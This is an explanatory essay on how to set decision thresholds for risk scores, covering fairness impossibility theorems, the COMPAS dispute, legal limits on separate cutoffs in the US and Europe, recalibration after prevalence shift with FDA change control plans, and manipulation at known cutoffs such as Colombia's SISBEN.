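Suppose the benefits office gets 2,000 claims from each of two groups. In group A, 10% of the claims are fraudulent, and in group B, 25% are. The signs of fraud are equally reliable in both groups. For example, 45% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones show strong signs. The model's inputs include each claimant's group, and its scores are calibrated in both groups.

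| Signs of fraud | A: fraudulent | A: honest | A: score | B: fraudulent | B: honest | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 225 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Moderate | 30 | 90 | 0.25 | 75 | 75 | 0.50 |
| Weak | 30 | 270 | 0.10 | 75 | 225 | 0.25 |
| None | 50 | 1,350 | 0.04 | 125 | 1,125 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the office flags only claims with strong signs of fraud in group A, but flags claims with strong or moderate signs in group B. It flags 5% of honest claimants in A and 10% in B, and catches 45% of the fraud in A and 60% in B. No other common threshold makes these rates equal across the two groups, unless it flags everyone or no one.

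The office can equalize the error rates by using a threshold of 0.25 for group A and 0.5 for group B. It then catches 60% of the fraud and flags 10% of the honest claims in both groups, but it has to flag another 120 people in group A, 90 of them honest. Precision is 40% in A and 67% in B, so an investigator has reason to take a flag from group B more seriously.

The office could instead remove the claimant's group from the model's inputs. Claims with strong signs would then score 0.66 in both groups, and claims with moderate signs would score 0.39. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only claims with strong signs, and the two groups would have equal error rates. But a score of 0.66 would mean a 50% chance of fraud in group A and a 75% chance in group B.

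### What the impossibility results prove

Two theorems show that this difficulty extends beyond the example. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions that a fair score might meet. The score is calibrated within each group, cases that are actually negative have the same average score in both groups, and so do cases that are actually positive. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if the groups have the same prevalence or the data allow perfect prediction.

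The reason is simple arithmetic. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of true positives. If the prevalence is *p*, the average score of true negatives is *x* and that of true positives is *y*, then

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

For group A this gives *y* = 1 − 9*x*, and for group B *y* = 1 − 3*x*. Both equations can hold for the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. In the table, the average score of honest claims is 0.079 in group A and 0.175 in group B.

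Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a judge's own estimates.

The second theorem concerns flags at a particular threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relied on the relation between precision, prevalence and error rates that lies behind the likelihood ratio wall:

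false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If a classifier has the same precision for two groups with different prevalence, its false positive rate and true positive rate cannot both be the same for the two groups. The only exceptions are a classifier whose flags are always right and one that catches no true cases.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS scores from Broward County. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often in both groups. Both claims were correct, and the groups' reoffending rates help explain why. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. At those rates, a tool with the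 same precision and true positive rate for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova also found a large gap in false positive rates at the higher cutoff that some critics preferred to ProPublica's.

Neither theorem says which condition to give up.

### The argument for equal error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argued that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to. They called this equal opportunity. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires that people who would default have the same chance as each other of getting a loan, whatever their group.

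Their best argument concerns who should bear the consequences of a lender's uncertainty. Credit scores tend to predict less well for minority groups, so more of the people in those groups who would repay a loan look risky. If the lender uses one threshold for everyone, it turns these people down, and it has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve enough applicants to include them, so it loses money on the others it approves who default. It can reduce that loss by collecting better data.

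Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Among applicants who would have repaid, Black applicants were much less likely than white or Asian applicants to qualify under a single threshold. Equal opportunity removes this gap by setting a separate threshold for each group. Equalized odds is more expensive because the lender's decisions for every group must be as inaccurate as those for the group it predicts worst. Equalized odds also requires two thresholds for each group, and the lender decides at random on applications that fall between them.

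Hardt and colleagues did not think unequal error rates prove discrimination. They constructed two situations with identical scores, outcomes and group labels. In the first, the score depended directly on a person's group, while in the second it depended only on something like wealth that differed between the groups. Most people would judge the two situations differently, but any test of error rates would give the same result for both.

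### The argument for one threshold

If a court detains people to prevent violence, and every detention does the same harm, the cost formula gives one threshold for everybody. A court with separate thresholds will release some people in one group while detaining less dangerous people in the other. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that a single threshold prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions, if the risk estimates are right.

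They then estimated the loss caused by departing from it, using 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County and a risk model that did not include race. In each comparison the court detained 30% of the defendants.

| What the court must equalise | Detainees a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
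| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

If false positive rates were equal for Black and white defendants, 140 of every 1,000 people in jail would be people whom a single threshold would have released, and 140 people who are more dangerous would be free in their place. But under the single threshold, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants.

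These harms depend on the decision to detain 30% of defendants. Stevenson and Mayson's survey on the harm of jail suggests that a court could justify detaining very few defendants, and the comparison might look different if so few were detained. Even so, anyone who accepts the purpose of the detention will find the argument hard to dismiss, because the people harmed by equal error rates include the victims of the extra crimes.

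Corbett-Davies and colleagues also showed that two groups can have unequal error rates even when their average risk is the same. If risk varies more widely in one group, more of its members will be above a high threshold.

### Costs that show up later

All these estimates treat the population as fixed, but a loan can change a borrower's prospects. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, November 2026) models a lender whose applicants come back. Borrowers' credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default, and the lender then applies the same thresholds to the new scores.

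Accepting applicants just below the break-even point costs the lender very little at first, and those who repay become better customers. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that if accepting such applicants from the disadvantaged group leaves them less costly to the lender, on average, than rejecting them would, then giving fairness little or no weight is never the best policy, because some fairer policy does at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. This result defines fairness as improving the worse-off group's position. A lender that instead aims to close the gap between the groups may also reject good applicants from the other group, and its gains then have to exceed that loss.

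In a simulation with credit scores of Black and white Americans, a default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points. Before any scores changed, the lender's most profitable thresholds were about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants. After scores changed, the lender gained from a lower threshold for Black applicants.

| Points gained by repaying | Black applicants' threshold above which a fairer policy was no worse for the lender |
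|---|---|
| 37.5 | About 620 |
| 75 | About 580 |
| 150 | About 550 |

The model covers one round of lending, and the researchers chose how many points borrowers' scores gain or lose. A lender can also improve its results while leaving its customers worse off. In an extreme version of the model, repaying earned no points and the lender measured its success by mistakes rather than money. Accepting more Black applicants led to more defaults, which lowered these applicants' scores. The lender then correctly rejected them, so its accuracy rose while they were worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues also acknowledge that the law may restrict separate thresholds in lending, so a lender might be unable to use these policies even if everyone gained.

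### Can one threshold mean different things?

The argument for a single threshold depends on a score meaning the same thing for everyone, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose half of the offenders in one neighbourhood get arrested, but only a quarter of those in another. A tool that predicts arrests would give a score of 0.2 to people with a 40% chance of offending in the first neighbourhood and an 80% chance in the second. The tool would be perfectly calibrated for arrests, but a court that detained everyone above 0.2 would be twice as strict with people from the first neighbourhood.

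On this view, separate thresholds can restore a common standard. But setting them requires knowing the two arrest rates, which the tool's training data do not contain. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods may distort arrest data, but think the problem is smaller for serious violence. They cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matched victims' descriptions of the offenders.

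Scores can also be more precise for one group than for another. In an example from the same article, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The tool uses past arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores them for white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups and the threshold is the same, yet the court detains only Black defendants. In the reverse case, American banks once judged applicants by the average income of their neighbourhood, which hid the good borrowers in poor areas. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore want auditors to inspect the algorithm itself as well as its decisions.

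### Separate cutoffs in American law

The U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* bars employers from using "different cutoff scores" for employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this rule, known as section 703(l), to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991 to target "race norming", which ranked people who took a general aptitude test against others of their own race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a later computer science proposal to convert scores in much the same way to equalise selection rates.

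Courts have allowed some separate physical fitness standards for men and women. The FBI required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees, and a man who completed 29 sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that an employer may set different numbers if they demand the same level of fitness from both sexes. This is the measurement argument again, since the same number of push-ups indicates different levels of fitness in men and women.

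Section 703(l) covers only employment. A court or a benefits office that set different thresholds by race would face a constitutional challenge, and judges apply their strictest test when government classifies people by race.

The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after it sees the results of a test. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam 25 of 43 white candidates passed, along with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The number of vacancies mattered more than the pass mark, because with eight posts to fill, only the top ten candidates were eligible, and all ten were white. The city discarded the results because it feared that Black and Hispanic firefighters would sue.

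The Court ruled, five to four, that this was itself racial discrimination. An employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a lawsuit, and a statistical gap isn't enough. The city had also suggested interpreting its rule on top scorers in a way that would have produced a more diverse list, but the Court said this would violate section 703(l). An employer that moves a cutoff because of the race of the people above it would probably face a similar ruling.

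Two legal scholars argue that this leaves room for some uses of group data. Deborah Hellman distinguishes using race to set a cutoff from using it to decide which other facts to consider. Whether a defendant has a stable address, for example, might predict reoffending well for white defendants and poorly for Black ones. A model could take race into account so that it used addresses only where they were informative, then apply one threshold to everyone. Hellman argues that this need not count as treating people differently because of their race.

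Pauline Kim emphasises timing. New Haven's firefighters had spent months studying for a known exam before the city discarded the results. When a developer tests several models for racial disparities before scoring anyone, no applicant has yet earned a place under any of them. *Ricci* also allows employers to consider fairness to all groups when designing a test. Both arguments seem stronger for design choices than for individual decisions, but they are not settled law. The Supreme Court has since ended race-conscious university admissions, and a developer who chose a model for its racial effects could expect a legal challenge.

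### Justifying a cutoff that excludes more of one group

Using the same cutoff for every group can also be illegal. Under Title VII, an employer whose test excludes far more of one group than of another (a disparate impact) must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. *Questions & Answers*, a guide to the federal guidelines on employee selection, calls such a test unlawful unless the employer has validated it or can otherwise justify it.

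The leading case on cutoffs concerned SEPTA, the transit agency for the Philadelphia area. From 1991, applicants for its police force had to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. 59% of men and 12% of women passed, according to Sharf's *Third Circuit's Lanning v. SEPTA Decision* (1999). In *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), Judge Mansmann wrote that a cutoff with such an unequal effect must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary" to do the job successfully. The cost formula sets the cutoff that best balances two errors, but under this standard the cutoff depends on whether people below it can do the work. An employer can't meet the standard by arguing that fitter officers are better.

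The judges disagreed about whether police work should be an exception. Judge Weis, dissenting in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, argued for a lighter burden where public safety is at stake and pointed out that SEPTA's officers patrolled alone and on foot. After a second trial, the Third Circuit accepted in *Lanning v. S.E. Pennsylvania Transp. Auth* (2002) that SEPTA had proved its case, and the cutoff survived. FindLaw's *What defines business necessity in the discrimination context* argued that the court had misapplied its own standard. Sharf reports that 86% of serving officers could pass the test by 1996, after training. About one in seven could not, which counts against the claim that the cutoff was a minimum.

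### The retreat from disparate impact since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritizing disparate impact cases and start repealing the rules behind them. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its regulations in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July. It will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule, a key tool used to* (2026).

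In August the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, gave up such cases too. The agency argues that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has rolled back its rules against discrimination in lending and faces two lawsuits over the change, Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports. It also withdrew advice on special credit programmes for underserved communities. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to dropping decades-old guidelines on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

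The effect varies by field. In employment, the duty to justify a cutoff is part of Title VII, so an agency cannot repeal it, and rejected applicants can still sue. In education and transport, the duty came from the agencies' own rules. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue to enforce such rules, so repealing the rules removes most of the federal protection. An American employer that sets a cutoff today has about the same legal duties as in 2024, but regulators are much less likely to enforce them.

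### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law still treats a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage as indirect discrimination unless the rule can be justified. Under EU directives, it must pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires it to be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Greek rule requiring police recruits of either sex to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded far more women than men, and the court doubted that it was necessary, since tests of physical ability could select suitable recruits.

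European law also permits "positive action" to help disadvantaged groups, but this rarely extends to separate cutoffs. EU law allows an employer to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, provided the preference isn't automatic. Britain has a similar tie-break rule for several protected groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated all 127 candidates who passed its assessment as equally qualified and then favoured some because of their background. The tribunal did not accept that passing the assessment made candidates equally qualified. Setting a low cutoff and then applying a preference would therefore be risky in Britain, and a lower cutoff for one group would be even harder to defend.

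### Changing the common threshold or the model

An organisation can often reduce a disparity by moving the common threshold instead of setting separate ones. If the benefits office raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, it would flag 75 honest claimants in group B instead of 150, and none in group A instead of 90. Honest people in both groups would be better off, though the remaining wrong flags would all fall on group B. The office would also miss another 165 frauds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that courts could move their common threshold, and also use better data and milder consequences, such as supervision in the community instead of jail.

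An organisation can also choose a different model. Two models may be equally accurate overall but make their mistakes about different people. Suppose each catches 300 frauds and wrongly flags 200 honest claimants, but 150 of the claimants wrongly flagged by the first model are from group B, compared with 110 for the second. The office loses no accuracy by using the second. Under Title VII, an employer that refuses an alternative like this can lose a case even if its existing test is related to the job.

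A better model can narrow the gaps between groups, but the impossibility results still apply unless it predicts perfectly. It can also be hard to prove that a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. New Haven argued that weighting the written and oral exams differently would have made some Black candidates eligible for promotion, but the Supreme Court found no evidence that this weighting was an equally good way to choose officers. A rejected applicant would have to prove the same thing with less information, because the employer usually holds the test data and the supplier holds the models it tried and discarded. Kim and several co-authors therefore argue that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models themselves.

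## What becomes of a fixed threshold when the population changes?

Suppose the benefits office keeps its model and its threshold of 0.4 for two years. When the office built the model, 10% of claims were fraudulent, and now 2% are. A claim that scores 0.4 used to have a 40% chance of being fraudulent and now has an 11% chance. By holding payment on that claim, the office now treats a miss as about eight times as bad as a false positive, up from 1.5 times two years earlier, although the managers never discussed the new ratio.

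A prevalence shift is a change in the base rate between the data an organisation used to choose its threshold and the cases it now classifies.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

A calibrated score reflects both how common fraud is and how strongly the details of a claim point to it. If only the first has changed, an analyst can correct the scores without retraining the model. The correction uses odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus itself:

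corrected odds = odds of the score × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

At a prevalence of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 2% they are 1 to 49, so the multiplier is 9/49, or about 0.18. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so its corrected odds are about 0.18, or a probability of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 used to imply that the two errors were equally bad, but it now implies that a miss is 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The exchange rate rises by the same factor at every other threshold.

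| Score | True chance at 10% prevalence | At 2% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 42% | 92% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 11% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 1% | 14% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.4% | 6% |

At a threshold of 0.4, the office still catches 60% of frauds and flags 4.4% of honest claims, but its precision has fallen from 60% to 22%.

The formula was already well known when Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, asked what to do if the new prevalence is unknown. Two methods can estimate it without anyone finding out which claims are fraudulent. The older one calculates the prevalence from the share of cases flagged and the classifier's known error rates. The benefits office now flags 5.6% of its claims, which, given its error rates, implies a prevalence of 2%. Saerens and colleagues proposed correcting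 the scores with a guess at the prevalence, taking the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeating. Starting from 10%, the office's next guesses would be 7.1%, 5.4% and 4.4%, and they would eventually settle at 2%.

In one experiment by Saerens and colleagues, a neural network was trained on artificial data with two equally large groups and then applied to data in which one group made up 10%. The new method estimated this share at 14.7% and the older one at 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the new method's estimate raised the share of right decisions from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true prevalence would have given. Saerens and colleagues also described a statistical test for whether prevalence has changed. In ten repetitions, it detected every real change and raised no false alarms.

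These corrections assume that only the proportions of fraudulent and honest claims have changed, and that each kind still looks as it did before. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that they may fail otherwise, and proposes treating each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses whose proportions can change separately. At the benefits office, one subclass of fraud might be people who hide income and another people who invent an address. If the office eliminated invented addresses but did nothing about hidden income, a single multiplier would be wrong for both kinds of claim.

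### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) tracked alerts at a fixed threshold as the patient population changed within a few weeks. The hospitals belonged to four health systems and used the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The researchers counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, up to one per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

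| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fourth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. This can explain why a larger share of the remaining patients set off alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose. At the old rate, 6,634 patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day. The additional alerts came from patients who were sicker than before, or ill in a different way.

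The study did not measure whether the alerts were right, so it can't show whether a threshold of 6 had become too low. Many alerts may have been correct, but Wong and colleagues point out that even correct ones might not have helped much, because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis. The two conditions did have different death rates at first. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) reports that in five Massachusetts hospitals, the death rate for sepsis caused by the new virus fell from 33.4% at the start of the pandemic to 14.9% by late 2022, while the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis stayed near 14.5%. Both the patients with sepsis and the patients without it had changed, so an assumption behind the odds correction had probably failed.

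The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many. A pause has the same effect as a threshold above every possible score. The nurses' workload made the shift easy to notice. If a hospital had capped its alerts, the workload would have stayed steady, and staff might not have noticed that the patients at the top of the list had changed.

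### A new version with the old cutoff

A threshold's meaning can also change when the supplier updates the model. Scores from two models are rarely comparable, even if both run from 0 to 100. The 24-hospital study used a cutoff of 6, while Tuttle and colleagues chose 25 for the sepsis model in their three hospitals. At 25, that model flagged about 14% of hospital stays. A quarter of stays had a highest score of 13 or more, so keeping the old cutoff of 6 would have flagged more than a quarter of them. Even hospitals that use the same version may need very different cutoffs, as the test of Epic's second version in four health systems showed.

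When the police replace Cognitec's software with Idemia's, they will probably notice that the threshold has to change, since 0.8 makes no sense on a scale that runs into the thousands. An update that keeps the same range but shifts the scores within it is more dangerous, because the settings screen still shows 0.4 and the office that approved it has no reason to check it again.

An office can prevent this by running both versions on the same cases before it switches, but it still has to decide whether to keep the old detection rate or the old workload. Suppose the old version caught 60 frauds with 100 flags, and the more accurate new version can catch 60 with 75 flags or 70 with 100. If a software engineer picks one of these settings during the upgrade, the engineer is making a decision that the office's managers may think they made years ago.

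### Drift among the cases nobody checks

An office usually learns the true outcome only for the cases its system flags, a problem researchers call selective labels. As a result, the office can see only some kinds of drift in its records.

When fraud falls from 10% to 2%, investigators find that most of their flags are wrong, and the drop in precision appears in the monthly figures. Suppose instead that fraud rises because 30 people who would have filed honest claims among the original 1,000 use a new trick to commit fraud, and their claims score 0.02. The office still flags 100 claims and finds 60 frauds, so its precision stays at 60%. But it now misses 70 frauds instead of 40, so its true positive rate drops from 60% to 46%.

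The two methods for estimating prevalence don't help here because the new frauds get the same scores as the honest claims they replaced. The share flagged and the average score stay the same, so both methods still return 10% when the true rate is 13%. Retraining on the office's records would make matters worse if unchecked claims are labelled as honest, as they were in Fremtind's data.

Software that monitors incoming data for changes can also miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supervising medical models. In a test, the system perfectly distinguished one hospital's patients from another's in batches of 100 or more. However, it compares only the inputs, and the paper leaves changes in their relationship to outcomes to future work.

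The office has to include the lowest-scoring claims in its random checks to find the new frauds. Of the 500 claims that score 0.02, 40 are now fraudulent instead of 10. A random check of 100 of them would find about eight frauds where the office expected two.

In hospitals, a useful sepsis alert may also be recorded as false if it prompts early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis. Analysts who recalibrate on those records would then raise the threshold in response to alerts that had worked.

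### Approving changes in advance

Recalibration means adjusting scores or thresholds to restore the meaning they had when someone approved them. Medicine has unusually detailed rules about who may do this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including many kinds of software, and a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, described in RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the FDA can instead authorise a list of future changes along with the device, as part of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

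The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how the three parts of a plan work: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

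The manufacturer makes the changes under its own quality system. It must name the triggers for retraining, such as a set amount of new data, a set date, or observed drift. It must also set the acceptance criteria beforehand, and if an update ultimately fails them, it must record the failure and leave the device unchanged. The FDA's approval covers the plan, so an update that follows the plan needs no further approval, but a change to the plan itself generally does. Although the guidance is not binding, an authorised plan has legal force, and a manufacturer that departs from it risks having its product seized.

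One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is close to a threshold decision. A manufacturer sells software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if the reduction is statistically significant and sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. With a margin of two percentage points, the new version could miss up to about 20 more emergencies in every 1,000. The margin limits the harm, but the plan doesn't specify how many false alarms must be eliminated for each additional missed emergency. Any statistically significant reduction, however small, would satisfy it.

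If the manufacturer had to compare each update only with the previous version, five updates could each lower performance by two points, for a total loss of ten. Comparing each one with the original device prevents this, and the FDA recommends testing against both the original and the previous version.

Manufacturers have started to use the plans for updates. The maker of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, had to show that its new version met the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. But such plans are still rare. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers consider this a missed opportunity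 and don't know why more manufacturers aren't using the plans.

Other regulators are taking a similar approach. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, says that planned changes should have clear bounds and that manufacturers should keep monitoring their cumulative effect. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider defined in advance also do not require a fresh assessment, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give.

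These rules control deliberate changes better than they detect drift in a device nobody has changed. The FDA's adverse event database collects individual incidents, and Afdideh and colleagues point out that a gradual decline in performance isn't a reportable event. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

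The plans also apply to manufacturers, but hospitals often choose alert cutoffs themselves and sometimes build the model. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic hospitals develop and use. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

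### Is an adjustment maintenance or a new decision?

An office that keeps the same threshold after prevalence shifts has still changed its policy, because the threshold now trades misses against false positives at a different rate. If the managers decided that a miss was 1.5 times as bad as a false positive, software that recalculates the cutoff every month applies that decision. Waiting for approval keeps the wrong ratio in force, perhaps for years if each change needs formal rulemaking. The share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled in about three weeks, faster than most committees could respond.

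The objection is that "keeping the policy the same" can mean several incompatible things. The table shows the benefits office's options per 10,000 claims after fraud falls to 2%. Before fraud fell, the office flagged 1,000 claims, 600 of them fraudulent.

| What the office keeps constant | Flags | Frauds caught, of 200 | Honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.4, and so both error rates | 556 | 120 | 436 |
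| Exchange rate of 1.5 | 189 | 80 | 109 |
| Workload of 1,000 flags | 1,000 | 129 | 871 |
| Precision of 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is empty because even the highest-scoring claims now have only a 42% chance of being fraudulent. The workload rule wrongly flags eight times as many people as the exchange-rate rule, and a programmer could describe applying either one as routine recalibration.

In the AEGIS demonstration, an automatic procedure approved a large shift between the two errors. The system repeatedly retrained a sepsis model and decided whether each new version could replace the old one. From the first version to the ninth retraining, sensitivity rose from 72% to 82% and the false positive rate from 7% to 14%. The system approved the later version without referring it to a clinician, because its rules allowed a false positive rate of up to 40%. Afdideh and colleagues describe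 those limits as illustrative, and a hospital might well have welcomed the extra detection. But false alarms among patients without sepsis doubled, which is the kind of change that nurses at Michigan complained about.

The case for automatic adjustment is therefore strong when the office has stated an exchange rate and only prevalence has shifted. An office could approve the ratio of 1.5, let the software move the cutoff between, say, 0.3 and 0.85, and require a named manager to approve any cutoff outside that range. A random sample of unflagged claims would test whether fraud still looks the way it did. A change in what counts as fraud, or in how serious a missed fraud is, would go back to whoever set the policy.

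An office that inherited a default cutoff, or chose one based on how many cases its staff could handle, has no agreed ratio for the software to preserve. Someone has to choose a row of the table the first time the office recalibrates.

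## What do people do when they know where the cutoff is?

Fraud rates and patient populations can drift even if nobody outside an organisation knows its cutoff, but people who know the cutoff can also respond to it. Applicants can change their own data to get past it, officials can change the data for them, and institutions can check less carefully on the side they consider safe. All three can produce a sudden jump in the data at the cutoff, so the jump alone doesn't show which one happened.

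### Bunching

American law has long required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $18,000 who wants to avoid a report might deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Thursday. Splitting deposits for this purpose is a crime, even if the money comes from a legal source. If many customers do it, a chart of cash deposits will show a pile just below $10,000, which economists call bunching, and a dip just above. A bank can look for it by adding up each customer's deposits over several days.

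*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) presents a test for whether people have chosen their side of a cutoff. Researchers often measure a programme's effect by comparing people just above and just below its cutoff, which works only if people did not choose their side. In McCrary's example, a doctor randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give everyone in room A a drug and everyone in room B a placebo. If patients find out, some will move to room A, and the doctor could detect this from the crowding there.

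The test counts people in narrow bands of the score, with no band crossing the cutoff. It fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side and compares the curves' heights at the cutoff. If there are 400 people per point just below and 200 just above, the estimated jump is ln(200) − ln(400), or about −0.69. Without manipulation, the jump should be close to zero. McCrary found no jump at 50% of the vote in elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can control the count precisely. He did find one in votes on bills inside the House, as one would expect, because members can bargain over a vote beforehand and see afterwards who kept a promise.

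The test can miss manipulation that goes in both directions. For example, teachers marking an exam that decides who must attend summer school might fail some students who would benefit from it and pass an equal number who would not. The number of students on each side of the cutoff would stay the same.

### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994 Colombia began to score poor households from 0 (poorest) to 100 using a door-to-door survey, the SISBEN. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipalities did the interviews and processed the answers.

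In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people. Some time after July 1997, local officials received a presentation and a pamphlet that explained the scoring formula. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it.

| Year of interview | Estimated jump at 47 |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 |
| 1995 | 0.08 |
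| 1996 | 0.08 |
| 1997 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

The unit is apparently the percentage of people interviewed who fall at each point of the score, which averages about 1%. The first four estimates are not statistically significant. National household surveys, which did not affect anyone's benefits, showed no jump at 47 in 1993, 1997 or 2003, so a recession or a quirk of the formula cannot easily explain the estimated jump.

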